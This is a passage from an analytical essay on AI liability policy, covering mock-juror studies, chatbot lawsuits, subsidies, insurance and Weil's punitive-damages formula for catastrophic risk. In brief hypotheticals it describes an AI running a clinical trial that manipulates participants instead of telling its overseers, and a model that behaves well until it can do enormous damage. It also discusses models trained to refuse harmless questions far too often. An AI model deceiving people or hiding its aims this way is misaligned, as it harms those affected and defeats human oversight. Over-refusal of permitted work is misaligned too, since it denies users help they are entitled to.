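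Liability can also reduce innovation, as Galasso and Luo (2022) documented in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* Around 1990, jaw implants containing Teflon failed in many patients, and the company that made them went bankrupt. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon. DuPont and other suppliers responded by restricting sales to makers of permanent implants. New patents for implants fell by about a third relative to patents for other medical devices. The study shows that suppliers can respond to liability by refusing to sell, even to makers of products that work well. It doesn't show whether patients ended up better or worse off, because patents measure invention rather than safety.

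### How jurors divide the blame for AI

How much an AI firm expects to pay depends partly on how juries assign fault. Researchers in Maryland and Missouri recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors for *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, published in November 2026. Each participant judged two of four accidents involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a deletion of business data. Participants first divided fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that deployed it. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't be legally at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

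Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both accidents, 36% blamed the AI system at least once. They gave it some of the blame in 97 judgments, about a quarter of the total. When they had to reassign the AI's share, they gave part of it to the victim or the user in 73% of those 97 judgments, rather than giving all of it to the deployer.

Three participants first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. One then moved the AI's whole share to the deployer, raising the deployer's share to 55%. Another divided the AI's share among the other parties in proportion to their existing shares, which put the deployer at 47%. The third cut the deployer's share to 30% and raised the victim's and the user's. For a $100,000 loss, under a rule that makes each defendant pay only its own share, the deployer would owe $55,000,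 $47,000 or $30,000.

The 73% figure overstates the problem because it includes people like the second participant, who only rescaled the remaining shares. Without them, the victim or the user received extra blame in 27% of the judgments. In three quarters of all judgments, participants never blamed the AI system, so the average deployer would save much less than these examples suggest. The victim's own conduct may matter more. In the data loss case, the victim had ignored two emails recommending backups, and participants gave him 41% of the blame on average once the AI was excluded. The supplier in the coding agent example could lose a large part of its award for the same reason.

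The researchers also tested whether jurors adjust their findings of fault to help victims get paid. Some participants learned that a small change in fault could cross a threshold that decided whether the victim recovered everything or nothing. Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed such a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in a control group. Given these results, the researchers recommend letting a victim collect the full award from any careless deployer or user. This would protect a victim when the user has no money, but not when the blame has shifted to the victim.

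The participants decided online, without lawyers or other jurors. Some studies of real verdicts suggest that juries do respond to such thresholds. The experiment also treated the developer and the deployer as a single company, and measured what jurors would do rather than how firms would react. A deployer that expects juries to blame users may have a reason to write better warnings, or just to emphasise in its terms of use that users must check everything.

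### Product changes after chatbot lawsuits

Chatbot companies have changed their products soon after families sued them. Character Technologies announced new safety measures for young users in October 2024, on the day Megan Garcia filed her suit. A year later it announced it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. OpenAI released parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, about a month after Adam Raine's parents sued.

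The companies faced a lot of pressure besides liability, so liability may not explain what they did. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and children in September 2025, and California enacted a law on such chatbots in October. The day before Character announced its ban, a group of senators introduced a bill to keep minors off these chatbots. Character mentioned news reports and questions from regulators when it explained the ban.

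Meta provides a comparison. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Within about two weeks, Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid such conversations with teenagers, although no family had brought a prominent case like Garcia's over its chatbots. Press and political pressure can therefore be enough to produce this kind of change. The comparison is rough because Meta was already defending many lawsuits over teenagers' use of its social networks.

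Lawsuits also create some of the publicity. Garcia's and the Raines' complaints let journalists and legislators read private conversations with chatbots. If that publicity made the companies act, the right to sue made children safer, but doubling the damages might not have made them much safer still.

No published study appears to relate AI developers' spending on safety to their exposure to liability. Such a study would be hard to do because developers don't publish comparable safety budgets, and some spending, such as training a model to follow instructions, improves both safety and the product. The new European directive will change the law for one large market this month, but developers often sell the same model everywhere. Americans may therefore get any safety improvements too, which would leave researchers without a comparison group.

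### From oil wells to AI developers

Pollution is probably the closest parallel to AI, because in both cases companies choose how much to spend on protecting strangers. Doctors and drivers are mostly individuals with insurance, and they have strong personal or professional reasons to be careful. Akey and Appel's pollution results should therefore usually count for more than those of a conflicting study of car accidents.

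The comparison with Texas is limited because most of the drillers were much smaller than a leading AI developer. Four fifths of the drillers in Boomhower's study had revenue of less than about $1 million a year, and even the largest fifth included many modest businesses. If a leading developer's coding agent deletes $1 million of data, the developer can easily pay, as the large drillers could for their losses, so requiring it to buy more insurance against that loss would probably change little. Its position is closer to that of the small drillers for a disaster that would cost $200 billion. The evidence on ability to pay is therefore most relevant to catastrophes, but these are also the events least like a leaking well.

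Regulators can check whether a driller has plugged a well, but they cannot check whether a developer has prevented a disaster that has never happened. A manager who has seen competitors pay for ordinary spills may take the next spill seriously and still dismiss a 1% chance of catastrophe as speculation. Researchers also have difficulty measuring effects on rare events. The UCLA Center for Health Policy Research (2022) warns that even studies of hospital safety may need to pool patients and outcomes to detect them. A law that cut the annual risk of an AI catastrophe from 1% to 0.5% could operate for decades without anyone being able to show that it worked.

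This evidence is also harder to apply to frontier AI because the industry has only a few leading developers. Akey and Appel estimated an average response across almost 7,000 parent companies, some of which presumably ignored the ruling. An average is useful for predicting what a whole industry will do, but one AI developer could account for most of the danger if its leaders are sure that their model is safe, or care more about being first than about losing money.

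Liability also seems more likely to improve safety where developers already know which precautions work, such as having a coding agent ask before it deletes files. A plant manager who wants to reduce waste can buy known equipment, so a stronger incentive produces less pollution. AI developers don't always know how to prevent a failure. Under pressure, they might add warnings and block harmless questions while leaving a deeper fault in the model. These measures would resemble the military doctors' extra tests, which cost money without visibly helping patients.

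None of these studies reliably estimates how much care an AI developer would take if the covered share were 25% rather than 100%. *Bestfoods* changed who paid only in cases where a subsidiary couldn't, and the malpractice caps limited only one part of an award. Pollution rose 5–9% after a partial change in liability, but a much larger gap could have a much larger effect. In the earlier worked example, large gaps did far more damage than small ones, which did almost none.

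Companies can also reorganise to avoid liability. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that American oil and gas companies often sell wells that earn little, especially to companies with lower revenue. The wells then produce about as much as similar wells that aren't sold, but their owners are less likely to plug them. An AI developer could similarly put its riskiest product into a subsidiary with few assets, or license the model to a startup that would go bankrupt after a serious accident. A law that tested only the parent company's ability to pay would not cover these arrangements.

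## External benefits as a reason to limit liability

Liability can make firms take more care, but it can also make them withdraw products, as the suppliers of implant materials did. Withdrawal isn't always a loss, because society is usually better off with less of an activity that, like the taxi rides, is worth less than its full cost.

The exception is an activity with external benefits, which are gains to other people that the firm isn't paid for. If a bank uses an AI model to find and fix a security flaw, its customers are safer, but they pay the model's developer nothing. A fully liable developer pays for all the harm its model does but is paid for only part of the benefit, so it may hold back a model that society would be better off having.

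The argument for limiting liability on this ground assumes that AI produces large gains its developers can't charge for, that full liability would therefore suppress useful releases, and that no workable subsidy could correct this. If all three assumptions are true, developers should pay for less than the full harm, or only for harm they cause by negligence. Ramakrishnan makes a detailed case for a negligence rule along these lines, arguing that a technology with so many uses is especially likely to benefit people who never pay for it.

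### Two capabilities that do equal harm

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release two capabilities. One finds security flaws in software, which helps both hackers and the people who fix the flaws. The other clones voices, which helps both fraudsters and the families of people who have lost their speech. The figures are invented and in millions of dollars a year.

| | Finding flaws | Cloning voices |
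|---|---|---|
| Developer's earnings | 5 | 5 |
| Benefit to others | 20 | 5 |
| Harm to others | 15 | 15 |
| Society's gain from release | 10 | −5 |
| Developer's gain if it pays for all the harm | −10 | −10 |
| Developer's gain if it pays for 20% of the harm | 2 | 2 |

Each capability earns the developer 5 and does 15 of harm, so no single covered share leads the developer to make the right decision about both. A fully liable developer withholds both, and society misses the 10 it would have gained from finding flaws. A developer that pays for less than a third of the harm releases both, and voice cloning leaves society 5 worse off.

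Ramakrishnan quotes an English judgment that leaves out external benefits. In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), sparks from a steam engine on a road set fire to a haystack. The judge said that if the owner's profit from such a machine would not pay for the damage, it "ought to be suppressed". The flaw finder should be suppressed under that test, since it earns 5 and does 15 of harm.

A negligence rule can distinguish the two capabilities if courts count everybody's benefits. Under Hand's formula, courts would do this by including what other people lose from a precaution in its burden. Withholding the flaw finder would cost the developer and others a total of 25 and prevent 15 of harm, so releasing it is reasonable and the developer owes nothing. Withholding the voice cloner would cost 10 and prevent 15 of harm, so a developer that released it would be negligent. *The Domain of Torts* argues that tort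 law already treats activities differently depending on whether their benefits are private or public.

External benefits are a better argument for negligence than for a cap on damages or for existing gaps in liability. The economic loss rule, for example, depends on the kind of loss the victim suffers, so it gives the same protection to a developer whose product helps millions of strangers as to one whose product helps only its customers.

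### Keeping liability and paying for the benefits

Shavell (2018) proposes keeping strict liability and having the state pay firms for the external benefits they create. Suppose a blasting job does $5,000 of harm to others and brings $1,000 of benefit to the surrounding community. The firm should pay $4,000, the harm minus the benefit. Strict liability makes its price $1,000 too high, which a $1,000 subsidy would correct. Negligence makes its price $4,000 too low if the firm takes due care. Without a subsidy, the better rule depends largely on the amounts, and negligence looks more attractive as the external benefit approaches the size of the harm.

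A subsidy would also lead the developer to the right choice on both capabilities. If the government paid the developer 20 for releasing the flaw finder and 5 for releasing the voice cloner, a fully liable developer would gain 10 from the first and lose 5 on the second, so it would release only the flaw finder.

Weil makes the same reply for AI, and notes that Congress has already allocated billions of dollars to grants and other support for it. Letting developers leave some of their harm unpaid would be a "poorly targeted implicit subsidy". In the table, at a covered share of 20%, the developer avoids paying 12 for each capability, although one of them brings four times as much benefit to others. The subsidy would also shrink if the product became safer. If the developer reduced the harm from voice cloning to 10, the subsidy for that capability would fall to 8.

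### Why a general subsidy may not help

Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy leaves the developer with the same reason to block a particular capability. Suppose the government pays the developer 20 a year for working on AI, whatever its model can do. The developer ends the year with 10 if it offers flaw finding and pays for the harm, but keeps all 20 if it blocks flaw finding. The subsidy would have to depend on the capability being available to change the decision.

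Many of a developer's choices are much narrower than this one. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a user who asks how much of a common medicine is safe to take. A developer can train its model to be more or less willing to answer such questions. If it had to pay whenever someone used an answer to hurt themselves, it might make the model refuse far too often. To correct this with payments, an agency would have to put a value on helpful answers about medicine, code, diagnoses and thousands of other subjects. Ramakrishnan doubts that a legislature would enact such a scheme or that anyone could run it well.

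A subsidy for each customer would do slightly better than a flat grant, because a model that refuses too much loses customers. But it would reward the answers that customers value, which may not be the ones that help other people.

The government could instead refund a developer part of the damages after it lost a lawsuit. Ramakrishnan thinks this would amount to a public compensation scheme for AI injuries, and a wasteful one, because victims would have to win a tort case to use it.

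Courts applying a negligence rule also have to value external benefits. This is easier in one way than setting a subsidy, because courts need to decide only whether the benefits exceed the harm, rather than calculate an amount. But jurors may undervalue the benefits, because they see the injured plaintiff and not the people whose software became safer. Ramakrishnan accepts that such mistakes and the cost of lawsuits could discourage useful releases even under negligence, and suggests that judges might dismiss more weak claims early. California's Supreme Court did something similar in *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), when it considered the effect of liability on the community, among other factors, and held that employers owed no duty to protect workers' families from Covid brought home from work.

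### Whether developers would withdraw or adapt

Shavell and Weil both allow for external benefits, so the first premise is not really in dispute. The third seems right about individual capabilities, even if governments can subsidise AI research in general. Most of the disagreement is about the second premise, that full liability would suppress useful releases. Weil thinks limited liability makes sense only if making developers pay would reduce the benefits to others by more than it reduced the harm, and if no better-targeted reward were available. If developers can make their systems much safer without losing most of the benefits, liability will mostly lead them to do that.

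The table left out options such as releasing a capability to a limited group first. Ramakrishnan reports that Anthropic gave a powerful recent model to organisations that look after critical infrastructure before releasing it more widely. Suppose the developer could offer flaw finding only to verified security teams. It would earn 2 instead of 5, others would gain 16 instead of 20, and the harm would fall from 15 to 1. A fully liable developer would gain 1 from this limited release, so it would go ahead without any subsidy, and society would gain 17. A developer that paid for 20% of the harm would gain slightly more by releasing the capability to everyone, and society would gain only 10.

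The result reverses if the limited release would leave out the people who need the capability most. If that release brought others a benefit of only 5, the fully liable developer would still choose it, but society would gain 6 instead of 10. So the case for limiting liability depends heavily on how much of the benefit remains after developers take the precautions that liability encourages.

How strongly external benefits justify limiting liability is likely to vary a lot. A coding agent that asks before deleting files keeps nearly all of its usefulness, so external benefits are a poor reason to excuse its developer from paying for deleted data. A model that answers questions about drug doses is a harder case, because the same answer can help a worried parent or someone planning to hurt themselves, and the developer often can't tell which one is asking. Earlier examples of useful speech about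 real people had the same difficulty.

Vaccines offer some support for the second premise. They protect people who haven't had them, and Ramakrishnan thinks fear of lawsuits probably drove some vaccines off the market or reduced their production. In 1986 Congress shielded manufacturers from liability for side effects that were unavoidable despite proper preparation and warnings. The law scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom, whom Ramakrishnan cites, credits the shield with reviving vaccine research and bringing new vaccines to market. But Congress also set up a programme to compensate injured patients, and vaccines must pass safety tests before sale. A shield for AI developers without similar measures would be a much bigger concession.

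Some supporters of strict liability would apply it only to unusually dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. This would avoid much of the problem with ordinary questions about medicine or code. Ramakrishnan objects that it would be hard to draw the line between, say, finding flaws in simple code and attacking a power grid. Ramakrishnan also argues that once many models can carry out cyberattacks, releasing another one openly might help defenders more than attackers, although it is still unclear which side gains more. The objection is weaker for pathogens, because biologists could get most of the benefit through restricted access.

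### Customers, regulators and strangers

Liability might also be unnecessary if firms already have other reasons to be safe. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that this is true of many widely sold products, such as drugs and cars. A company that injures its customers loses sales, and it usually has to meet safety regulations too. The safety benefit of liability is only what it adds to these incentives. Polinsky and Shavell cite studies of several such products, none of which found a measurable improvement from liability. They doubt that such small gains justify the system's high legal costs.

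Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, defend product liability against this attack, but they say the courts that created its modern form relied largely on instrumental reasons. It therefore seems fair to ask whether product liability has the effects those courts wanted. Hylton (2013) thinks economic theory can only suggest what the effects might be, and that any reliable verdict will need empirical work.

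AI models are widely used, and customers and journalists notice when a chatbot gives dangerous advice. But regulation is a weaker substitute for lawsuits with AI than with drugs or cars, because American rules on developing and releasing AI models are, in Ramakrishnan's word, "anemic". So even for harm to users, Polinsky and Shavell's argument only partly applies to AI.

They don't extend the market argument to harm that a firm does to strangers. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion in the quarter of the Exxon Valdez spill to $23.6 billion in the next. The rise is weak evidence by itself, because revenue also depends on the price of oil, but drivers had no self-interested reason to avoid Exxon's petrol. The difference between customers and strangers also explains how Shavell could doubt the value of product liability in 2010 and defend strict liability in 2018, when most of the examples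 involved strangers such as pedestrians and people living near railways.

Customers may even prefer less cautious AI. The retailer that hired the coding agent may want one that works quickly without stopping to ask, although that puts the supplier's records at risk. The retailer would care more about that risk if the supplier could sue it, but then the pressure to be careful would come from liability.

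A company's reputation also depends partly on lawsuits. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that the bad publicity from a lawsuit can deter a company more than the damages do. Plaintiffs who have to prove negligence uncover documents about what the company knew, and private lawsuits have helped start car recalls this way. A law that stopped people from suing AI developers could therefore weaken the market pressure that was supposed to replace the lawsuits.

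### Paying to insure the same injury twice

Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off. Many legal scholars favour strict liability for companies that sell AI because carelessness is hard to prove when a system is opaque. Geistfeld points out that many victims already have health insurance. If the company's liability insurance covers the same injuries, customers pay for both kinds of cover, one of them through higher prices. The extra safety may not be worth the extra cost. The argument could influence judges because Geistfeld is the reporter for the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI.

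Suppose an AI health app causes injuries that cost its users $10 million a year in medical bills, all covered by their own insurance, and nobody can prove negligence. Strict liability makes the developer more careful and reduces the bills to $8 million. The developer's insurer now pays users $8 million in damages, and legal and administrative costs come to another $8 million. Users bear both costs through higher prices and lawyers' fees. They get the damages back, but the other $8 million is spent to prevent $2 million of injuries. Even this comparison overstates the benefit of strict liability, because it counts the damages at full value to people whose insurers have already paid their bills.

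The argument for limiting liability is strongest for injured customers with good health insurance. It is weaker for bystanders, who benefit from the extra safety without paying the product's higher price. It is also weaker for losses such as a deleted database, which health insurance doesn't cover, because liability would duplicate less of the compensation that insurance already provides.

A cheaper way of paying victims would also reduce the problem. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue proposes a federal scheme for some AI injuries, modelled on workers' compensation. Officials would award benefits from a fixed schedule, and victims would give up their right to sue under state law for the harms it covered. Existing law would still govern financial and legal advice from AI.

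Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are more optimistic that companies will be able to buy insurance. Cyber insurance also began with a few small policies, and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They may be right about ordinary injuries, although insurers' new exclusions for AI make it less safe to rely on existing policies, as they do. But Geistfeld asks whether a policy is worth its cost to customers, and an insurer's willingness to sell it doesn't show that it is.

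### Contracts in place of lawsuits

Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, wants contracts to handle much of what tort law handles now. His *How Should AI Liability Work?* argues that American innovation has often depended on limited liability, citing Covid vaccines, SpaceX launches, mobile phone towers and social media. Software companies have mostly avoided tort suits by selling their products as is and disclaiming responsibility in their terms. Ball expects courts to start holding AI developers liable anyway, and would rather design an alternative than defend the current system.

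In this system, AI agents acting for the developer and the customer would negotiate how to share the risks of each use. A florist might get generous protection and a hospital much less, because the hospital's risks are greater. Customers would know in advance what they would receive if the AI failed, instead of depending on the outcome of a lawsuit. In return, developers that took part would be shielded from tort claims. Legislators could set minimum terms, and developers would have to publish information about how their models were trained and how they performed.

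Ball also describes two compromises that use more familiar legal tools. Companies could receive immunity or firm limits on liability in exchange for meeting technical standards set by a regulator. Or they could earn protection by voluntarily following best practices written by the industry or a standards body, and risk being sued if they didn't. The second compromise would work only if the practices were demanding, and an industry writing its own rules has a reason to make them easy.

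The contract proposal could work well between a developer and a business that understands what it is buying. The retailer could ask for compensation if the agent deleted the retailer's files, or accept more risk for a lower price. The proposal does much less for the supplier. A reader commenting on Ball's essay points out that a bystander doesn't have to contract with an AI company, and that the terms anyone would accept depend on what tort law would give them without a contract. The developer can also improve the agent much more easily than a bystander can. The reader adds that high legal costs are a reason to make lawsuits cheaper, especially since those costs usually hurt the victim more than the company.

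Ball says that contracts could include compensation for third parties. But if the shield protected the retailer and the developer from the supplier's claims, they would have little reason to include compensation for the supplier, since both would save money by leaving it out. Legislators could require them to compensate the supplier in full. That would protect the supplier, but it would amount to liability.

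LawAI, a legal research group, likewise argues that liability is needed for third-party harms that markets don't address. It adds that deep disagreement about how dangerous AI will be makes liability more useful.

Ball accepts that contracts would not be enough for catastrophes, such as a pandemic that began with a drug company's AI research. But Ball doubts that ordinary liability would achieve much either, because managers tend to ignore such extreme losses instead of spending money to prevent them. For these risks, the essay suggests collective insurance like the nuclear industry's, or a safe harbour with technical standards specifically for catastrophes.

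## Damages set above the compensable loss

Courts can also order a defendant to pay more than the plaintiff lost, usually by awarding punitive damages on top of compensation to punish or deter. Judges and juries mostly treat punitive damages as a response to outrageous behaviour. Economists see them as a way to charge a firm for harm it would otherwise not pay for, whether or not it behaved outrageously.

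### The damages multiplier

Suppose a strictly liable firm pays for harm only one time in four, because most victims never find out who caused their losses. Call the chance of paying q, the harm H and the damages D. The firm pays qD on average for each accident, which equals the harm if

D = H/q.

Damages should therefore equal the harm, H, divided by the chance of paying, q. When q is a quarter, damages are 4H, of which H is compensation and 3H is punitive.

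In an earlier example, a coding agent destroyed records worth $1 million at each of four suppliers, and only one supplier won in court. If that supplier collected $4 million, the firm would pay for all the harm it did. The strictly liable firm spent $4 million on care because it paid for only a quarter of the harm. If damages were four times the loss, it would go back to spending $9 million, the best level.

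Polinsky and Shavell, in *Punitive Damages* (1998), conclude that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, an injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. If a firm is sure to pay (q = 1), compensation is enough, however badly the firm behaved. Calandrillo, in *Penalizing Punitive Damages* (2010), takes the same view and warns that unnecessary punitive damages lead people to buy too few useful products. He would also award punitive damages against a firm that did nothing egregious, if it could easily have escaped liability.

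Polinsky and Shavell mention that punitive damages might also be justified as a way to take away gains that society doesn't regard as legitimate. A man who makes a sexual picture of a colleague to humiliate her might be willing to pay compensation for her distress. Society has no reason to count his enjoyment as a benefit, so the damages can be high enough to stop him altogether.

Each kind of accident needs its own multiplier. Suppose a developer causes $10 million of harm a year in obvious accidents, for which it always pays, and another $10 million in hidden accidents, for which it pays one time in ten. A court could multiply every award by 1.82 and collect the right total of $20 million. But the developer would pay $18.2 million for the obvious accidents and only $1.8 million for the hidden ones, so it would spend too much on preventing the first kind and too little on preventing the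 second.

Firms can also change how likely they are to pay damages. If courts always doubled damages, an AI company could halve its payments by keeping so few logs that only half as many victims could trace their losses to it. Courts would have to use a higher multiplier for companies that make harm hard to trace.

A multiplier can sometimes make up for losses that courts don't compensate. If a deletion causes $1 million of recoverable damage and $1 million of lost trade that nobody can recover, doubling the award makes the firm pay for both. This works when the same precautions prevent both losses. Doubling the award for deletions would not deter a firm from releasing a chatbot that causes distress, because preventing distress takes different precautions.

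*Deterrence and Damages* argues that the multiplier is almost never necessary, because smaller awards, some perhaps even less than the harm, can often deter just as well. In the earlier negligence example, damages of a quarter of the harm were just enough to make the firm take proper care. But the argument for a multiplier applies again if courts make a careless firm pay only for accidents its carelessness caused.

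### Charging for a catastrophe that has not happened

A damages multiplier doesn't add deterrence when the harm already exceeds what the firm can pay. A firm with $10 billion that causes a $200 billion disaster loses $10 billion whether the court awards $200 billion or $800 billion. Courts can use a multiplier to make up for cases in which a firm escapes liability, but here the shortfall arises because the firm lacks the money to pay.

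*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes collecting damages for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, the developer would pay punitive damages for the catastrophe it risked. Weil's Noema essay *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates them into taking part instead of telling its human overseers. Some of them suffer side effects and sue. The system deceived people to finish a task, and a more capable system with the same fault might do far more damage.

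Suppose that each year a developer's model has a 1% chance of causing a $100 million incident and a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected annual harm is $1 million from incidents and $100 million from catastrophes. If the developer would pay in full for an incident and, for simplicity, nothing after a catastrophe, ordinary damages would cover about 1% of the expected harm.

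To collect the other $100 million a year from an incident that happens once in a hundred years, a court would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages to each award, 100 times the compensation. The developer would then expect to pay 1% of $10.1 billion, or $101 million a year, which equals the total expected harm.

The developer also needs to be able to pay $10.1 billion. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil put the largest available insurance policies at around $10 billion. Weil would start by treating harm above a fairly low limit as uninsurable, and would raise the limit for a company that showed it could buy more cover. But insurance might not pay the punitive part of the award, because some states, including California and New York, don't let companies insure against punitive damages.

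Damages this large can also create new risks. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer facing ruinous damages might behave more recklessly before the trial, for example by releasing a dangerous model early, in the hope of earning enough to stay in business.

### Preventing incidents without preventing catastrophe

If the $10 billion award is fixed, the developer has a very strong reason to prevent incidents but no reason to prevent catastrophes. The table shows what different improvements would save each year.

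| Improvement | Saving to society | Saving to the developer with a fixed award | Saving to the developer with a recalculated award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the chance of an incident | $0.5 million | $50.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Halve the chance of a catastrophe | $50 million | $0 | $50 million |
| Halve both | $50.5 million | $50.5 million | $50.5 million |

With a fixed award, the developer would spend up to $50.5 million on a filter that stopped half of the incidents, even if the filter left the risk of catastrophe unchanged. For instance, the developer might train its model not to deceive patients in clinical trials without removing the model's tendency to deceive people elsewhere. The filter could even make society less safe, because fewer incidents would give people less warning.

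The last column shows how Weil's calculation could avoid this problem. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the punitive award in a particular case as

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA).

N is the expected harm from catastrophes for which nobody could collect damages. CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. In the example, N is $100 million, CP is $100 million and CT is $1 million, so the award is $10 billion.

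If the developer halves the chance of an incident, CT falls to $500,000 and the award for each incident doubles to $20 billion. The developer then pays punitive damages half as often but twice as much each time, so it saves only the ordinary compensation. If it halves the chance of a catastrophe, N falls to $50 million, the award falls to $5 billion, and the developer saves $50 million a year. These are the right incentives, provided the jury notices both changes and the developer can pay. A developer with only $10 billion would pay no more when the award rose to $20 billion, so it would gain about $50 million by preventing half of the incidents.

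The last part of the formula concerns how closely an incident is related to the catastrophe. EP, the elasticity, measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions halve the chance of the injury, the elasticity is 1 when they also halve the chance of catastrophe and 0.2 when they reduce it by only 10%. EA is the average elasticity for all the compensable harms.

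Suppose half of the expected incidents involve a model deceiving patients, with an elasticity of 1, and half involve arithmetic mistakes in their doses, with an elasticity of 0.2, so the average is 0.6. A deception case would then carry punitive damages of about $16.7 billion, and a dosing case about $3.3 billion. The developer would have five times as much reason to prevent deception, which makes sense because those precautions also do more to prevent a catastrophe.

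This part of the formula helps most when juries can't tell exactly how much catastrophic risk a developer has removed. The last row of the table shows that even a fixed award gives the right incentive if the same precautions reduce both risks equally. But the formula only divides N among the available incidents. If every kind of incident had an elasticity of 0.2, each elasticity would equal the average, and the developer would still owe the full $10 billion for an incident that had little to do with the catastrophe. Weil has said that punitive damages should be available only to the extent that the cheapest precautions against an incident would also reduce the catastrophic risk. That would require a further limit on the award, which would keep the developer from paying for some of the catastrophic risk.

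The punitive award also depends heavily on how CT is defined. Weil defines it as expected harm, but suggests that courts could estimate it from the harm the system had done before its developer withdrew it. After a single $100 million incident, that estimate would set CT at $100 million and reduce the punitive award from $10 billion to $100 million. The developer would then expect to pay only $1 million a year in punitive damages for a catastrophic risk that costs society $100 million a year. The two versions differ most when incidents are rare. If the system causes many small incidents, they give similar results because the harm done will be close to the harm expected.

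Weil accepts that the scheme would work badly if smaller incidents were rare, or if the people running AI companies expected them to be. In the example, if a smaller incident were no more likely than the catastrophe, the award for each one would have to be $1 trillion. No developer could pay that, which is the problem the scheme was meant to solve. If an AI system behaved well until it could do enormous damage, there would be no smaller cases in which to collect damages.

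### Estimating the chance of catastrophe

Under Weil's proposal, juries would estimate N after hearing from expert witnesses, who would rely partly on tests of AI models by groups such as METR and Apollo Research. For each way a catastrophe could happen, testers would use separate tests to estimate the chance that the model could cause it and the chance that it would if it could. Suppose they put the chance that a model could disable a power grid at 20%, and the chance that it would if it could at 0.05%. Multiplying these gives 0.01%, the chance of catastrophe in the example. Weil regards the total from all such scenarios as a lower bound, because testers will miss some.

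Small probabilities are very hard to estimate this way. If the model never attacked the grid in 10,000 tests, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.03%. In the example, the right award could be anything from nothing to $6 billion, even if the tests perfectly resembled real use.

Much larger sums are possible if the catastrophe is extinction. In the AXRP interview, Weil imagined a system with a 0.01% chance of killing a million people and a 0.0001% chance of killing everyone. At $10 million per life, roughly what American regulators use, the expected loss is $1 billion from the first risk and $80 billion from the second, even counting only people alive today. If an expert thought extinction was ten times less likely, the second figure would fall to $8 billion, and nobody has data that could show which estimate is right.

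Juries would also have to avoid hindsight. Weil wants them to estimate the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it when the developer trained or released the model, using what the developer knew or should have known. In the written proposal, he says that estimates for each route to catastrophe should not rise just because an incident occurred. In the interview, he allowed some updating, because the way a system failed can reveal what the developer should have known. The distinction makes sense, but jurors who have just spent weeks hearing about the incident would find it hard to apply.

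Weil doesn't think juries need to be accurate in every case, because a developer responds to the average award it expects. If the right punitive award is $10 billion and juries award either $5 billion or $15 billion with equal probability, the average is still right. But this works only if the developer can pay the higher award. If it has only $10 billion, it pays $5 billion half the time and $10 billion the other half, for an average of $7.5 billion. Random errors therefore weaken deterrence when they push awards above what the developer can pay.

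Even if awards are correct on average, deterrence depends on juries being able to tell safer developers from more dangerous ones. Suppose juries always use an industry average of $100 million for N. They would collect roughly the right total, but a developer that halved its chance of causing a catastrophe would save almost nothing. It would save more if juries always doubled the true figure but reduced the award when a developer made its model safer, though this might also discourage useful releases.

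The scheme has an advantage over relying on developers' own judgment. A chief executive who thinks AI catastrophe is a fantasy may still expect incidents to happen and juries to take the risk of catastrophe seriously, and would then have a financial reason to guard against it.

### Chen and Hua on autonomy and research

Chen and Hua (2024) reach a related result in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, which uses an economic model of partly autonomous products such as self-driving cars. A revised version appeared in the *Economic Journal* in 2026. According to *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025), the firm in the model chooses how much to invest in safety and how much control to leave to the user. Mistakes by either the AI or the user can injure third parties, and the AI adds a risk of harm so large that the firm could not realistically pay for it.

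Chen and Hua find that making the firm pay more than the harm from ordinary AI accidents can increase welfare by reducing excessive autonomy. Suppose a carmaker is deciding whether to let its AI drive in cities as well as on motorways. City driving would earn it $5 million a year and cause $2 million of ordinary accidents. It would also add $6 million of expected harm from a catastrophe, such as a fault that makes every car crash at once. If the carmaker pays only for ordinary accidents, it gains $3 million by allowing city driving, although society loses $3 million. If it had to pay four times the loss from ordinary accidents, it would owe $8 million, the same as the total expected harm, so it would keep the AI out of cities.

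*Product Safety in the Age of AI* (Hua, 2024) adds that the best level of liability differs for the AI and the human user even when they cause identical losses. With cars, one likely reason is that only the AI's driving adds to the risk that every car will crash at once.

Higher liability can also reduce safety research. For example, a carmaker whose AI drives less gains less from making it drive better. Chen and Hua show that society can still be better off, because the reduction in autonomy is worth more than the lost research.

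In Chen and Hua's model, how well liability works depends on the kind of research the firm can do. Suppose city driving earns $10 million instead, so society gains from it, and the carmaker still pays four times its ordinary losses. Research that halves both ordinary accidents and the risk of catastrophe would save society $4 million a year and the carmaker the same amount. Chen and Hua call this balanced research and find that a well-designed liability rule can then lead to efficient choices of both research and autonomy.

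But if the research halves only the risk of catastrophe, society saves $3 million and the carmaker saves nothing. Increasing the multiplier wouldn't help, since ordinary accidents would be just as common as before. Chen and Hua conclude that liability can't achieve full efficiency in this case and that regulation limiting the extreme risk can do better.

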